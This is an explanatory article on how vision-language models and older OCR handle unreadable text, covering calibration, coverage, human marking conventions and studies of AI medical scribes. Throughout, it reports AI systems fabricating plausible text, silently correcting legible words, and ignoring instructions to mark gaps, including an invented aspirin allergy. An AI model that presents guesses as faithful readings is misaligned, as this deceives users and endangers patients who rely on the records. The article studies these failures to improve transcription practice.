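# Confidence and Abstention in AI Document Transcription

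## Transcription, confidence and abstention

Transcription means copying a source's words exactly, including any errors. Clerks and archivists did this by hand for centuries. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts images of text into text, later took over much of the work. Many organisations are now replacing that software with vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. Both people and machines encounter text they cannot read, and abstention means declining to give a reading of it. To abstain well, a transcriber needs a measure of confidence, which is an estimate of how likely a reading is to be right.

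A handwritten prescription for a blood thinner might read "warfarin 2.5 mg daily", with a smudge across the number. A system could return the line with the right dose, or it could return "warfarin 5 mg daily", which doubles the dose. It could also return "warfarin [illegible] mg daily", or leave out the dose and return "warfarin daily", with no sign that anything is missing.

The line with 5 mg contains a fabrication, which is text that the source does not support but that the system presents as if it had read it there. A fabrication can also be right by luck. If the system could not read the smudge and wrote 2.5 because that is a common dose, a pharmacist who sees only the output cannot tell that it guessed. Much of the literature calls this "hallucination", without an agreed definition. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for text that is linguistically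 plausible but either lacks direct visual evidence in the image or contradicts it. Under this definition, misreading an "e" as a "c" on a worn scan is still an ordinary recognition error.

A silent correction replaces legible text with something more plausible without flagging the change. Suppose a prescriber clearly wrote "25 mg" by mistake and the output has "2.5 mg". The output makes better medical sense, but the pharmacist who would have called the prescriber about a tenfold overdose now has no reason to. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filling a gap where evidence is missing from overriding evidence that is clearly visible but improbable. Most of the VLMs tested sometimes overrode visible evidence.

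"Warfarin daily" is a silent omission because source text is missing and nothing in the line shows it. A marked gap is an explicit sign, such as "[illegible]", in place of text that the transcriber did not read. A flag is a weaker sign that marks the transcriber's reading as possibly wrong, as in "2.5 [?] mg". Only the marked gap is an abstention, because with a flag the transcriber still gives a reading. A system can abstain on a span (a continuous stretch of text, from one character to several lines), on a field such as the dose, or on a whole document.

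### Older OCR engines and vision-language models

Early OCR engines cleaned up the image, cut each line into characters, measured features of each shape and used a classifier to choose the best-matching letter or digit. With deep learning, a neural network trained on transcribed examples can recognise a whole line without cutting it up first. Gardella and colleagues describe most deep learning systems as still running in stages, with one component finding the layout of the page, another locating the text and another recognising it. Errors in an early stage carry into the later ones, so if the layout component misses a column, the recogniser never receives it.

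A VLM has a different construction. A vision encoder turns the page image into numerical features, a connector translates those features into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the transcription one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If *x* is the image and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens, the model assigns a transcription the probability

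P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*).

Each factor depends on the image and the text so far. The text contributes the language prior, which is how likely each next word would be without the image. The image usually determines the next token when the print is sharp, but when the print is smudged, the image narrows the choice much less and the prior has more influence. For a smudged dose after "warfarin", the model might give "5" a probability of 0.45, "2.5" 0.35 and everything else 0.20 (invented numbers). A system that always picks the most likely token then writes "5", with nothing to distinguish it from the other words on the line.

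Older engines have little or nothing with which to fill in the missing shapes. Some use a word list to decide between close candidates, but Lee and colleagues describe the two traditional systems they tested, Tesseract and docTR, as having essentially no language prior. Such an engine might read the smudged "2.5" as "Z;S" or a scatter of punctuation. That output is obviously useless, so a reader will go back to the page, whereas the VLM's "5" gives no reason to check. Explicitly telling a VLM to mark unreadable text may not help. Most of the VLMs that Gardella and colleagues ran on an unreadable patch of microfilm filled it with plausible words, even though the prompt told them to mark such places.

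The contrast has exceptions on both sides. When an older engine misreads one digit as another, the result looks as plausible as any other number, because a wrong digit doesn't create a misspelling. VLMs, meanwhile, sometimes fail visibly. Gardella and colleagues saw models fall into endless repetition, often at long rows of dots, and omit large parts of a page.

### Error rates

The standard measure of transcription quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the fewest single-character edits that turn the output into a correct reference text, and divides by the length of the reference:

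CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the reference.

Word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words. The line "warfarin 2.5 mg daily" has 21 characters, counting spaces, and four words. The four outputs score as follows.

| Output | Kind of result | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin 2.5 mg daily | correct | 0% | 0% |
| warfarin 5 mg daily | fabrication | 2/21 = 9.5% | 1/4 = 25% |
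| warfarin [illegible] mg daily | marked gap | 11/21 = 52% | 1/4 = 25% |
| warfarin daily | silent omission | 7/21 = 33% | 2/4 = 50% |

The line that doubles the dose has the lowest character error rate (CER) of the three imperfect lines, and the line that leaves a gap instead of guessing has the highest, so CER needs changes before it can score abstention.

Gardella and colleagues tested how well 17 openly available systems, one of them in two modes, transcribed 175 page images from microfilms of Uruguayan military-dictatorship records, most of them typewritten. The VLM Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.72% and a median WER of 5.01%. Tesseract, a long-established OCR engine, had medians of 11.86% and 29.63%. Qwen's mean CER was much higher than its median, at 11.17%, because it copied most pages almost perfectly and failed badly on a few. That mean was slightly worse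 than the 10.23% of docTR, an older-style pipeline whose median was more than three times Qwen's. A user who has only the overall figure cannot tell which pages failed, and needs the system to give a confidence for each reading to identify them.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 (or a percentage) attached to a reading, and it must be clear whether that reading is a character, a line or some other unit. If a system assigns 99% confidence to each character in the 21-character prescription line and its errors are independent, it should assign only about 81% to the whole line, because 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.81.

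Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated system, for every confidence level *c*, a fraction *c* of the readings given that confidence are correct. If such a system assigns 90% confidence to 200 readings, 180 of them should be correct.

A system decides when to abstain by comparing its confidence in each reading with a threshold. It gives the readings at or above the threshold and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of items for which the system gives a reading. If it reads 80 of 100 doses and leaves 20 as marked gaps, its coverage is 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among the readings it gives. If 4 of those 80 doses are wrong, the selective risk is 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a system could bring its selective risk to zero by reading one easy dose correctly and abstaining on the other 99.

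An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a system reads 950 of 1,000 handwritten doses correctly and assigns 99.9% confidence to every reading. That accuracy is respectable for poor handwriting, but a hospital that relied on the confidence figure would expect about one error when there were actually 50.

Good calibration does not guarantee that confidences are useful for abstaining. Suppose a system reads 800 of 1,000 doses correctly and attaches 80% confidence to each. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all the readings or none. A second system also reads 800 correctly, but it attaches 99% confidence to 500 doses, of which it gets 495 right, and 61% to the other 500, of which it gets 305 right. It too is perfectly calibrated, and with a threshold of 90% it has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 1%, and sends the difficult half to a person.

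Statisticians call this ability to separate good readings from bad ones discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving both figures in the last example, to 49.5% and 30.5%, would ruin the calibration, but a threshold of 40% would still divide the doses in the same way. Bad calibration can therefore often be corrected, because someone with enough checked readings can work out how often readings with a stated confidence of 99.9% are correct. Rescaling can't improve discrimination in a system that gives every reading the same confidence.

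### How human transcribers mark doubt

Scholars who edit damaged texts have usually wanted more options than a reading or a blank. In 1931 classicists meeting at Leiden agreed on a common set of signs for editions of inscriptions and papyri, now known as the Leiden conventions. A dot under a letter means that its traces are ambiguous out of context. Three dots stand for three letters that are present but illegible, and three dots inside square brackets stand for three letters that are lost. Letters inside square brackets are the editor's restoration of lost text. Readers can therefore distinguish the surviving text from what the editor thinks was once there, and can often tell how much is missing.

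Digital editions make similar distinctions with the markup of the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for encoding texts so that computers can process them. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* has an empty "gap" element for places where nothing can be read. The encoder can add the cause and extent of the gap, such as three illegible words in the closing line of a letter by Sydney Smith. The "unclear" element encloses text that the transcriber has read without full confidence. The "supplied" element encloses text that the transcriber could not read and has taken from another copy or conjectured, and it can include the conjecturer's name.

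These choices depend on the transcriber's confidence. In the manuscript of the Elder Edda, a collection of Old Norse poems, rubbing has damaged the last three letters of "daga". A transcriber who can still read them with confidence marks them only as damaged. A less confident one marks them as unclear. One who cannot read them but accepts the conjecture of the scholar Finnur Jónsson marks them as supplied and credits him. In the next line, four letters are beyond recovery, so the transcriber leaves a gap.

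Human readers also rely on context. TEI gives the example of a hasty manuscript by the poet Robert Southey in which the last six letters of "attention" are hard to make out but reasonably certain from the rest of the sentence. A VLM might well complete the word the same way. The editor also encloses the six letters in an "unclear" element, so that later readers know which part of the word to check. For errors in the source, TEI lets an editor record the original form and a correction side by side, so the editor doesn't have to correct the text silently.

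In TEI, an editor can rate the certainty of a correction as "medium" or, with a more elaborate mechanism, as a number such as 0.7. With enough of these numbers and some way of finding out the truth later, one could test an editor's calibration the same way as a machine's. Projects adapt the scheme to their needs. For example, under the encoding manual of the Beckett Digital Manuscript Project (BDMP), transcribers put educated guesses inside "unclear" tags and, where a word is wholly illegible, put one "x" for each letter inside the same tags.

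Medical and court transcribers mostly work from sound, but they face the same decision. AAERT's *Transcriber Tips*, from an American association of court reporters and transcribers, separates "inaudible" (nobody could hear it) from "indiscernible" (nobody could make it out) and "unintelligible" (it made no sense). Typists at the transcription company Atomic Scribe write a word plainly if they are at least 95% sure of it. Below 95% they mark it as inaudible, adding a "sounds like" guess if they are at least 85% sure. Typists' estimates of their own certainty may be as badly calibrated as any model's.

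Medical dictation has stricter rules about guessing. The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI) is a professional body for people who type up and edit doctors' dictation. Its *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) rules out a "best guess" and puts accuracy before completeness. When a transcriber leaves a blank, the clinician receives a query and is expected to resolve it before signing the report. An earlier AHDI position statement, *Verbatim Transcription* (2006), also forbids transcribers to "close up" the space where an unintelligible word belongs, which would make the transcript look complete.

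The same statement opposes strictly verbatim typing. It recommends that transcribers correct grammar and obvious slips, but leave a flagged blank where they are uncertain and the change could affect the medical meaning. An archivist would object to many of these corrections, so a system built for medical transcription will make mistakes by archival standards, and vice versa.

In its 2025 guidance, AHDI also warns that a report full of blanks may mean the transcriber needs more training or is avoiding research to work faster. It says that before leaving a blank, the transcriber should replay the dictation at other speeds, look for the same information elsewhere in the report, consult reference works and the patient's chart, and ask a more senior colleague to listen.

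## Why models write plausible text that is not on the page

A VLM decides what to write by combining the image with its language prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, describes how an ideal reader would combine them. For a candidate text *t* and an image *x*,

P(*t* | *x*) = P(*x* | *t*) × P(*t*) / P(*x*).

P(*t*) is the prior, the probability of the text before anyone looks at the page. P(*x* | *t*) is the visual evidence, the probability that a page bearing this text would produce this image. P(*x*) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when a reader compares two of them, *a* and *b*:

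P(*a* | *x*) / P(*b* | *x*) = [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] × [P(*x* | *a*) / P(*x* | *b*)].

The odds after seeing the page are therefore the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the image fits one candidate than the other.

### A smudged dose

Suppose the dose on a smudged prescription is either "50 mg" or "60 mg". Doctors prescribe 50 mg of this drug nine times as often as 60 mg, so the prior favours 50 by 9 to 1. The first digit looks more like a 6, and the image favours 60 by 3 to 1. The combined odds for 50 are 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1, so 50 is still more likely, with a probability of 0.75.

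Writing "50 mg" is a reasonable guess even though the shape alone suggests "60 mg", because over many smudges like this one, "50 mg" would be right three times in four and "60 mg" only once. The model's error is that it doesn't mark the reading as a guess.

With the prior held at 9 to 1, the result depends on how clear the image is.

| Image favours 60 by | Probability of 50 | More likely reading |
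|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (nothing visible) | 0.90 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.50 | tie |
| 100 to 1 | 0.08 | 60 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.01 | 60 |

When the ink has gone completely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader has only the prior to go on. The probability of 50 is then 0.90, higher than when part of a 6 was showing. A system can therefore be more confident about a digit that is completely missing than about one that is partly visible.

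The calculation is reliable only if the prior fits the documents being read. At a clinic that prescribes the two doses equally often, 60 would be the more likely reading of the same smudge, with a probability of 0.75, but a model with a 9 to 1 prior favoring 50 from general medical text would still write 50. The OCR model Surya may have had a similar mismatch on the Uruguayan records, where Gardella and colleagues found that it often turned ambiguous Spanish words into English ones.

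Bayes' rule ranks the texts that might be on the page. "[illegible]" is not one of those texts, so a VLM will write it only if training or the prompt has made it likely where the image is poor. Training on degraded images can teach a model to write "[illegible]", but grading that rewards guessing can teach it to guess instead.

### How strongly the prior pulls

A VLM doesn't apply Bayes' rule as a separate step, so its behaviour could differ from the ideal. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) measured how four openly available VLMs weigh conflicting evidence. They gave the models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a text passage that supported different answers. For example, an image of an invoice showed the number 100001 and the passage gave it as 52479. They then degraded the image with blur, the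 passage with random words, or both.

Their analysis uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The model's preference between the two answers is

*s* = *π* + *β*₁*e*₁ + *β*₂*e*₂,

where *π* is its preference when it has only the question (the prior), *e*₁ is the evidence from the passage and *e*₂ is the evidence from the image. An ideal reader who treats the two sources as independent would give each a weight *β* of 1. Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from cases in which at most one source was degraded, and then predicted the preferences in cases where both were. The predictions accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. A rival rule, under which the model simply follows whichever source makes it more confident, did clearly worse.

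Barua and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave its prior, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule would give it. Three of the models were close to that, with estimates between 1.01 and 1.19. The fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, relied on its prior less than an ideal reader would, with estimates between 0.53 and 0.66.

The weight on the image was below 1 for all four models, at 0.75 to 0.93 for images of documents. Giving the image too little weight has much the same effect as too strong a prior. If the image of the dose favoured 60 by 15 to 1, an ideal reader would write 60 despite the 9 to 1 prior against it. A weight of 0.75 on the image shrinks those odds to about 7.6 to 1, which is too low to outweigh the prior. Noise in the measurements can lower such estimates, so real models may be closer to the ideal. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of single questions,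 the image weights on their two sets of photographs rose to between 0.84 and 1.12.

This is the most direct measurement of the prior's influence, but the task was answering questions. A model transcribing a document has no competing passage and must choose among far more than two candidates. Barua and colleagues also didn't vary the prior separately from the evidence.

The strength of the visual evidence depends on the model as well as the page, since a model that stores the page coarsely keeps less visual detail. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* using DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM designed to compress a page into very few visual tokens (the units in which it stores the image). They replaced key words in 112 English pages with absurd ones, so that "the Speaker" became "the Squeaker". In the model's most compressed mode, precision fell from 88.0%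 to 76.8%. In the least compressed of the three modes they tested, it fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%. The model relied more on its prior when it had less visual detail, as Bayes' rule predicts.

They also replaced whole pages with random letters, for which a language prior is useless. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell to 20% in its most compressed mode and 62% in its least compressed one. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, lost 4.9 points and scored 89.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from language rather than vision. That may overstate the prior's role, because random letters probably also take more tokens to write than ordinary words, which makes the task harder in other ways.

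### Filling a gap where the evidence is gone

The prior can lead a model both to fill gaps and to override legible text. Even a perfect Bayesian reader could fill gaps, because if it can't abstain, its best choice is the most likely text. Overriding legible text is harder to justify, since clear print should outweigh almost any prior.

Gardella and colleagues documented both in the Berrutti archive, a collection of more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators of human rights abuses rely on such records. The scans are pure black and white, without shades of grey, and have heavy noise and overlapping marks. Uruguay's national human rights institution cleared the 175 pages in the study for release.

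The prompt told the models to preserve spelling, abbreviations, dates and numbers as written, not to invent missing text, and to use "[ilegible]" only for unreadable text.

Most of the VLMs still filled the unreadable patch of microfilm, and different models wrote different words. Gardella and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that the words came from the models' priors, since surviving traces of ink would have led the models to the same reading. Systems that accept only a fixed prompt never received the instruction, so their guesses don't show whether they would have followed it.

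VLMs also added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. This may happen because another name is always a likely continuation after a long run of names. Such additions barely affect CER. Even Qwen 3.6's median of 1.72% comes to about 34 wrong characters on a 2,000-character page, enough for several invented surnames.

### Overriding text that is legible

In other Berrutti documents, VLMs replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, and left the rest of the sentence intact. Most of the replaced words were clearly legible. The models also corrected spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged, so a reader can't infer from one preserved error that the model preserved the others.

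In their error analysis, Gardella and colleagues present examples of each failure without giving rates, so their work shows that these errors happen in real archives but not how often. For privacy reasons, they tested only models they could run on their own machines.

Lee and colleagues measured how often models override legible text. Their benchmark, FaithC4, has 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took ordinary web text, altered about 5% of the characters and printed the result cleanly, so the altered text is always legible and is also the correct answer. They altered words in three ways:

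- scrambling the letters, so that "standard" becomes "sdanartd" (in English and Korean only);
- swapping in letters of similar shape, which gives "stsndord";
- swapping in random letters, which gives "xkpmewqi".

They ran 15 systems on these pages and on unaltered copies. On the English pages, word error rate rose by at most 0.72 percentage points for the two traditional engines, by up to 3.42 points for VLMs built for OCR, and by up to 6.90 points for general-purpose VLMs.

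To separate rewriting from ordinary misreading, Lee and colleagues measured what share of the errors on scrambled words were the original word. It ranged from 0% for the traditional engines to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B, a VLM built for OCR. Lee and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as shares of all the altered words, which would make rewriting look far more common than it was. olmOCR misread only 4.81% of the scrambled words, so it restored about 2.8% of them. The table gives the figures for some of the systems, and its third column is calculated from the first two.

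| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored | Error rate on unaltered words, compared with clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 1.4 times |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 1.2 times |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% | 3.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% | 6.3 times |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% | 7.3 times |
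| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% | 5.9 times |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% | 9.0 times |

Each English page had about 44 scrambled words, of which olmOCR silently restored a little over one and InternVL about two. This rate is low for a search index but high for a legal exhibit.

The errors also spread to unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of the words on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled text, or 7.3 times the rate. That was the largest increase among the general-purpose VLMs, although by its figures olmOCR's error rate rose about ninefold. On a typical page, Qwen3-VL-4B misread about 16 unaltered words and fewer than two scrambled ones, so a user who checked only the odd-looking words would miss most of the errors. Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting and this spread have a common cause, because models that do more of one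 tend to do more of the other, but they did not test this.

Gemini-3-Flash is an important exception. It is a general-purpose VLM, but none of its errors on scrambled English words restored the original, and its word error rate rose by at most 0.23 points, about the same as for traditional OCR. On clean pages it misread 0.35% of words, the same as Qwen3.5-4B, so a test on clean text would not have distinguished them. Lee and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the strength of each model's language prior, but they don't explain why Gemini-3-Flash differs. Its results show that a strong general model can avoid rewriting words. In Korean, its word error rate rose more, by 1.3 to 2.1 points.

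Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model made fewer errors on clean pages than the 2-billion-parameter model, but scrambling raised its word error rate by 1.44 points, compared with 0.97 for the smaller model.

FaithC4 alters only words of four or more letters and never numbers, so it does not measure how often models rewrite doses, dates or sums of money. Lee and colleagues tested something closer to these, product codes such as "B0CNSR37BD" in 150 real documents. Small VLMs that worked directly from the page images had a median score of 68.6%, against 93.5% for systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to a second model. The comparison favours the two-step systems, however, because the small VLMs had to find the codes as well as read them, while the two-step systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable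 model, for the second step.

### Prior or unfamiliar text?

A model that does badly on altered text might be following its prior, or it might read unusual letter sequences poorly. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by altering printed texts in Ancient Greek and Arabic and running five VLMs and two traditional engines on them. At the highest level of character changes, the median rise in CER for Greek was 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the VLMs and 2.8 to 6.1 for the traditional engines. For Arabic, it was 10.6 to 26.2 points for the VLMs and 2.5 to 5.7 for the traditional engines. Reordering the words without altering them had little effect on any system.

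Karamolegkou and colleagues then compared the probabilities that three models gave each token with and without the image, using real scans of Greek books. If a wrong word is about as probable without the image, the prior is the likely source. The image contributed less to olmOCR's whole-word substitutions than to its confusions of one or two letters, which fits the prior explanation. The opposite was true of Qwen3-VL-8B, so that model was apparently misreading the image when it substituted whole words. A smaller Qwen model showed no clear difference. The same kind of error can therefore have different causes in different models.

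Too strong a prior is only part of the problem, because reducing its influence doesn't help everywhere. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested M3ID, a method that boosts the tokens that the image makes more likely. It lowered the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek, but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. They also tried the reverse, giving finished transcriptions to a language model to correct without the image. This significantly improved the results of four of the seven systems in Greek and made those of six worse in Arabic. A prior helps when it fits the text being transcribed, so the same correction step can improve transcriptions of one collection and add errors to those of another.

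### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues also looked for where rewriting begins inside Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input through 36 successive layers. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to read it, first as originally printed and then in each altered form. At every fourth layer and at the last, they measured how closely the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes at that layer, matched the one for the unaltered word. They also measured how much attention the model gave to the part of the image containing the word, meaning how heavily it weighted those pixels.

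The representations stayed almost identical up to layer 12 and then diverged. By the last layer, their similarity (where 1 means identical in direction) had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words and 0.32 for random letters. At some early and late layers, the model gave scrambled words about twice as much attention as the originals. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but sometimes still writes the original word.

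Lee and colleagues report that the model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of those with lookalike letters and none of those with random letters. The random-letter result fits the Bayesian account, since no real word is close enough to a string like "xkpmewqi" for the prior to favour. The figure for scrambled words works out at 20 out of 409, and 19 of those 20 were in the quarter of the sample whose representations had moved least from the original. Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model restores a word when the alteration barely shifts its representation, and copies the word when the shift is large.

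Part of that link is expected, because a model computes the first token of its answer from the last layer. If it answers with the original word, its last-layer representation will tend to resemble the one that the original word produced. The measurement shows where the two outcomes separate but doesn't establish why the shift is small in some cases and large in others.

Word length seems to matter. Of the 20 restored words, 18 had four to six letters and none had more than seven. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters, but 20 cases are too few to distinguish a cutoff from a steep decline.

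Sometimes the model answered with another word from the page, such as "keto" for "health" in a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet. Lee and colleagues treat this as a more severe form of the same failure. But the model also gave a wrong word for 2.8% of unaltered words, compared with about 4% of altered ones, so in many of these cases it may simply have failed to find the highlighted word.

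Rewriting may also reflect how a model interprets its task. The instruction in the main experiment, "Extract all text", doesn't specify whether to keep typos, so a model might give the text the writer meant instead of the text on the page. Lee and colleagues gave two models a longer prompt that warned of typos and scrambled words and told them not to correct anything. This reduced the rise in word error rate by roughly 30% to 50%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the rise on scrambled pages fell from 2.04 points to 1.07, but the error rate on clean pages increased from 0.29% to 0.66%.

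## The harm done by invented text, missing text and marked gaps

A model that cannot read part of a page can invent the text, omit it silently or mark the gap. Useful questions for comparing the harm are whether a reader can notice the fault, whether anyone can repair it from the output alone, how far it spreads into other records and who is harmed.

If a model transcribes a smudged prescription for 2.5 mg of warfarin as "warfarin 5 mg daily", the doubled dose can pass unnoticed into the pharmacy's records, the patient's medication list and the notes of the next hospital that admits them. If the model leaves out the dose and writes "warfarin daily", the pharmacist will probably phone the prescriber, because every prescription needs a dose. But if it drops a separate line with "allergic to penicillin", the rest will look complete and nobody will phone. Marking the gap, as in "warfarin [illegible]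 mg daily", also leads to a phone call, which takes a few minutes and makes the patient wait.

| | Fabrication | Silent omission | Marked gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader notice it? | Rarely, without the source | Only if they expect something there | Yes |
| Can anyone repair it from the output alone? | No, and nothing shows where to look | No, and nothing shows where to look | No, but the mark shows where to look |
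| How far does it spread? | Other records copy it as a fact | Other records copy the absence, which may pass for a "no" | Other records copy the gap, if their software keeps the mark |
| Who bears the cost? | Whoever relies on the record or appears in it | Whoever relies on the record or appears in it | Mostly the person who has to resolve it |

The missing words exist only in the source, so even a marked gap is permanent if an office has shredded the paper, though later readers will at least know that text is missing.

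### Swapped digits and invented phrases

Machines put false text into copies before anyone used language models for transcription. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office scanners changed the digits in documents. He had scanned a building plan with three rooms of different sizes, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13 square metres. The cause was image compression. To save space, the scanners cut each page into small patches, stored one copy of any patches that looked alike and reused it wherever they occurred. If a "6" looked enough like an "8", the scanner pasted in a sharp "8". Xerox first linked the problem to a low quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced it at higher settings, and the company released a software fix.

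Readers would have doubted a blurred digit, but these digits were crisp. People also tend to treat a scan as the original, so anyone who checked a transcription against one of these scans would have confirmed the wrong number.

In a more recent case, from speech, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about people. Invented text was more common when speakers paused for longer, as one would expect if the prior has most influence where there is least evidence. The harm therefore falls more heavily on people who have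 difficulty speaking.

### Errors in AI-written medical notes

The best current evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and write the clinical note. Their error rates can't be applied to document transcription, because scribes work from speech and summarise as well as transcribe. Summarising involves selecting, rewording and rearranging, which introduces errors that copying does not. But scribes' errors show what can happen when a machine writes into a medical record.

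In Ontario, the provincial procurement agency tested scribes before approving vendors. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) has the results for the 20 vendors that won approval:

- 9 invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, or a finding of "no masses";
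- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of them had such gaps in both.

These figures count vendors, and one bad note was enough for a vendor to be included, so they don't show how often a scribe makes mistakes. They may also make the systems look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that vendors could have run a recording several times or edited the result. Accuracy was worth only 4% of the total score and had no pass mark. On average, the approved vendors got 12 of the 20 points available for it.

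The provincial minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, responded that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, similarly called the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. However, the province did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

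The patient watchdog Healthwatch England began studying AI scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In August 2026 it warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes one case from the warning, in which a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination. Patients' reports show that some errors get past clinicians, but not how often this happens.

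Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed audit, *One note in three*. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, read each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of those, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 errors that survived were in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total.

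That percentage depends heavily on how strict the checking is. Fox and colleagues had the stricter of the two checking models recheck a sample of 115 notes, this time with a lenient instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The model accepted 79.0% of the proposed errors, up from 9.3%. The share of sampled notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the original procedure to 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

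Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing the verdicts. One, an author of the study, confirmed 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the other, an outsider, confirmed 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be real. Either the procedure is very strict or clinicians tend to agree that a suggested error is an error. These samples are too small and one-sided to tell which.

The table lists the six largest groups of errors. The last column is a judgement about whether each could also occur in plain copying.

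| Kind of error | Errors found | Could occur in copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medications missing or wrong | 111 | Yes |
| Invented name or sex of the patient | 93 | Yes, for names |
| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | Yes |
| "Yesterday" and similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | Unlikely |
| Patient's account written up as a physical examination | 42 | Unlikely |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | Unlikely |

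The 618 errors include repeats, and one way of grouping them leaves about 265 distinct errors. The audit may also overstate how often the scribes invent names and dates, because they had no patient record to take them from. Without those two kinds of error, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Several of the errors began with sound that the scribe could not make out. In one recording the patient's name is inaudible, and the note gives it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another, a patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note lists an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A human transcriber following the medical rules would have left a flagged blank in both places. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked such gaps, so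 the share they filled in is unknown.

### What reviewers catch

Regulators, like the Ontario minister, rely on review. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this exemption depends on that check.

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how well such checks work on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In their simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors (summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing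 an error. 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

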